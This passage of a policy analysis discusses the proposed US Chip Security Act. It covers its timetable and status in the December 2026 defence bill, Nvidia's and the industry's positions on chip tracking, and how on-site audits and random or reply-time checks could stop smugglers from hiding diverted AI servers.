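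On the March timetable, if the Act became law in December 2026, exporters might not need a basic mechanism until December 2027 or a stronger one until December 2030, though Commerce could act sooner. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* lists measures that governments could introduce in about a year, which suggests that the first deadline is realistic but not ambitious. The March version also allows, but does not require, Commerce to keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip. Rehman wants that record to be compulsory, and without the record an auditor would have no complete list to check.

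The Chip Security Act was not yet law on 9 December 2026. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that a senior House Republican had released the text of the annual defence bill the day before, with new requirements for companies to track their chips, and that the House could vote that week. *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (Business Times, 2026) lists the Act as one of three chip measures in the bill and says that Congress was on track to pass the bill within days. The president would then have to sign it. Congress removed a different chip measure from the previous year's defence bill after Nvidia lobbied against it.

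The same bill would require Commerce to license remote access to AI chips, according to Chris McGuire, a former White House official cited by Shepardson and Freifeld. Nvidia supports giving the November rule a basis in statute. A future administration could rewrite the rule on its own but would need Congress to repeal a statute.

The chip industry has resisted tracking. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster, a co-sponsor of the Act, told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia representatives had privately responded to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond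 to the magazine's request for comment.

Foster supports the bill, but Nvidia's decision later that month to require its own tracking tool makes his account more credible. The objection that tracking is infeasible is now hard to defend for the newest chips. The objection that it is untested remains partly fair, because most customers who have installed the tool so far did so willingly, and a determined smuggler would try to disable it. This is a good reason to run a trial period like the one CSET proposes. CAIS Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, argues that exporters would also benefit, because BIS could approve more sales if it could check where the chips went.

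Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, criticises the on-site option for a different reason. The March version calls for "periodic" audits, which could mean visits on predictable dates. An operator who knew the date could bring diverted servers back for the day. The 128 servers in the earlier example weigh about 17 tonnes, so one cargo flight could bring them all back.

Port inspections are also fairly predictable, but a shipowner who repairs a corroded hull in time has done what the inspector wanted. A smuggler can borrow back 128 servers for a day to pass a check without correcting the violation.

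Random visits would solve this, but if each site had a one-in-twelve chance of a visit each month, about 35% of sites would go a whole year without one. Commerce could also set a maximum interval between visits, as the Paris regime does for ships, and give sites a day's notice or less. Between visits, it could ask for reply-time checks at unannounced moments, when servers brought back only for an audit would be somewhere else.
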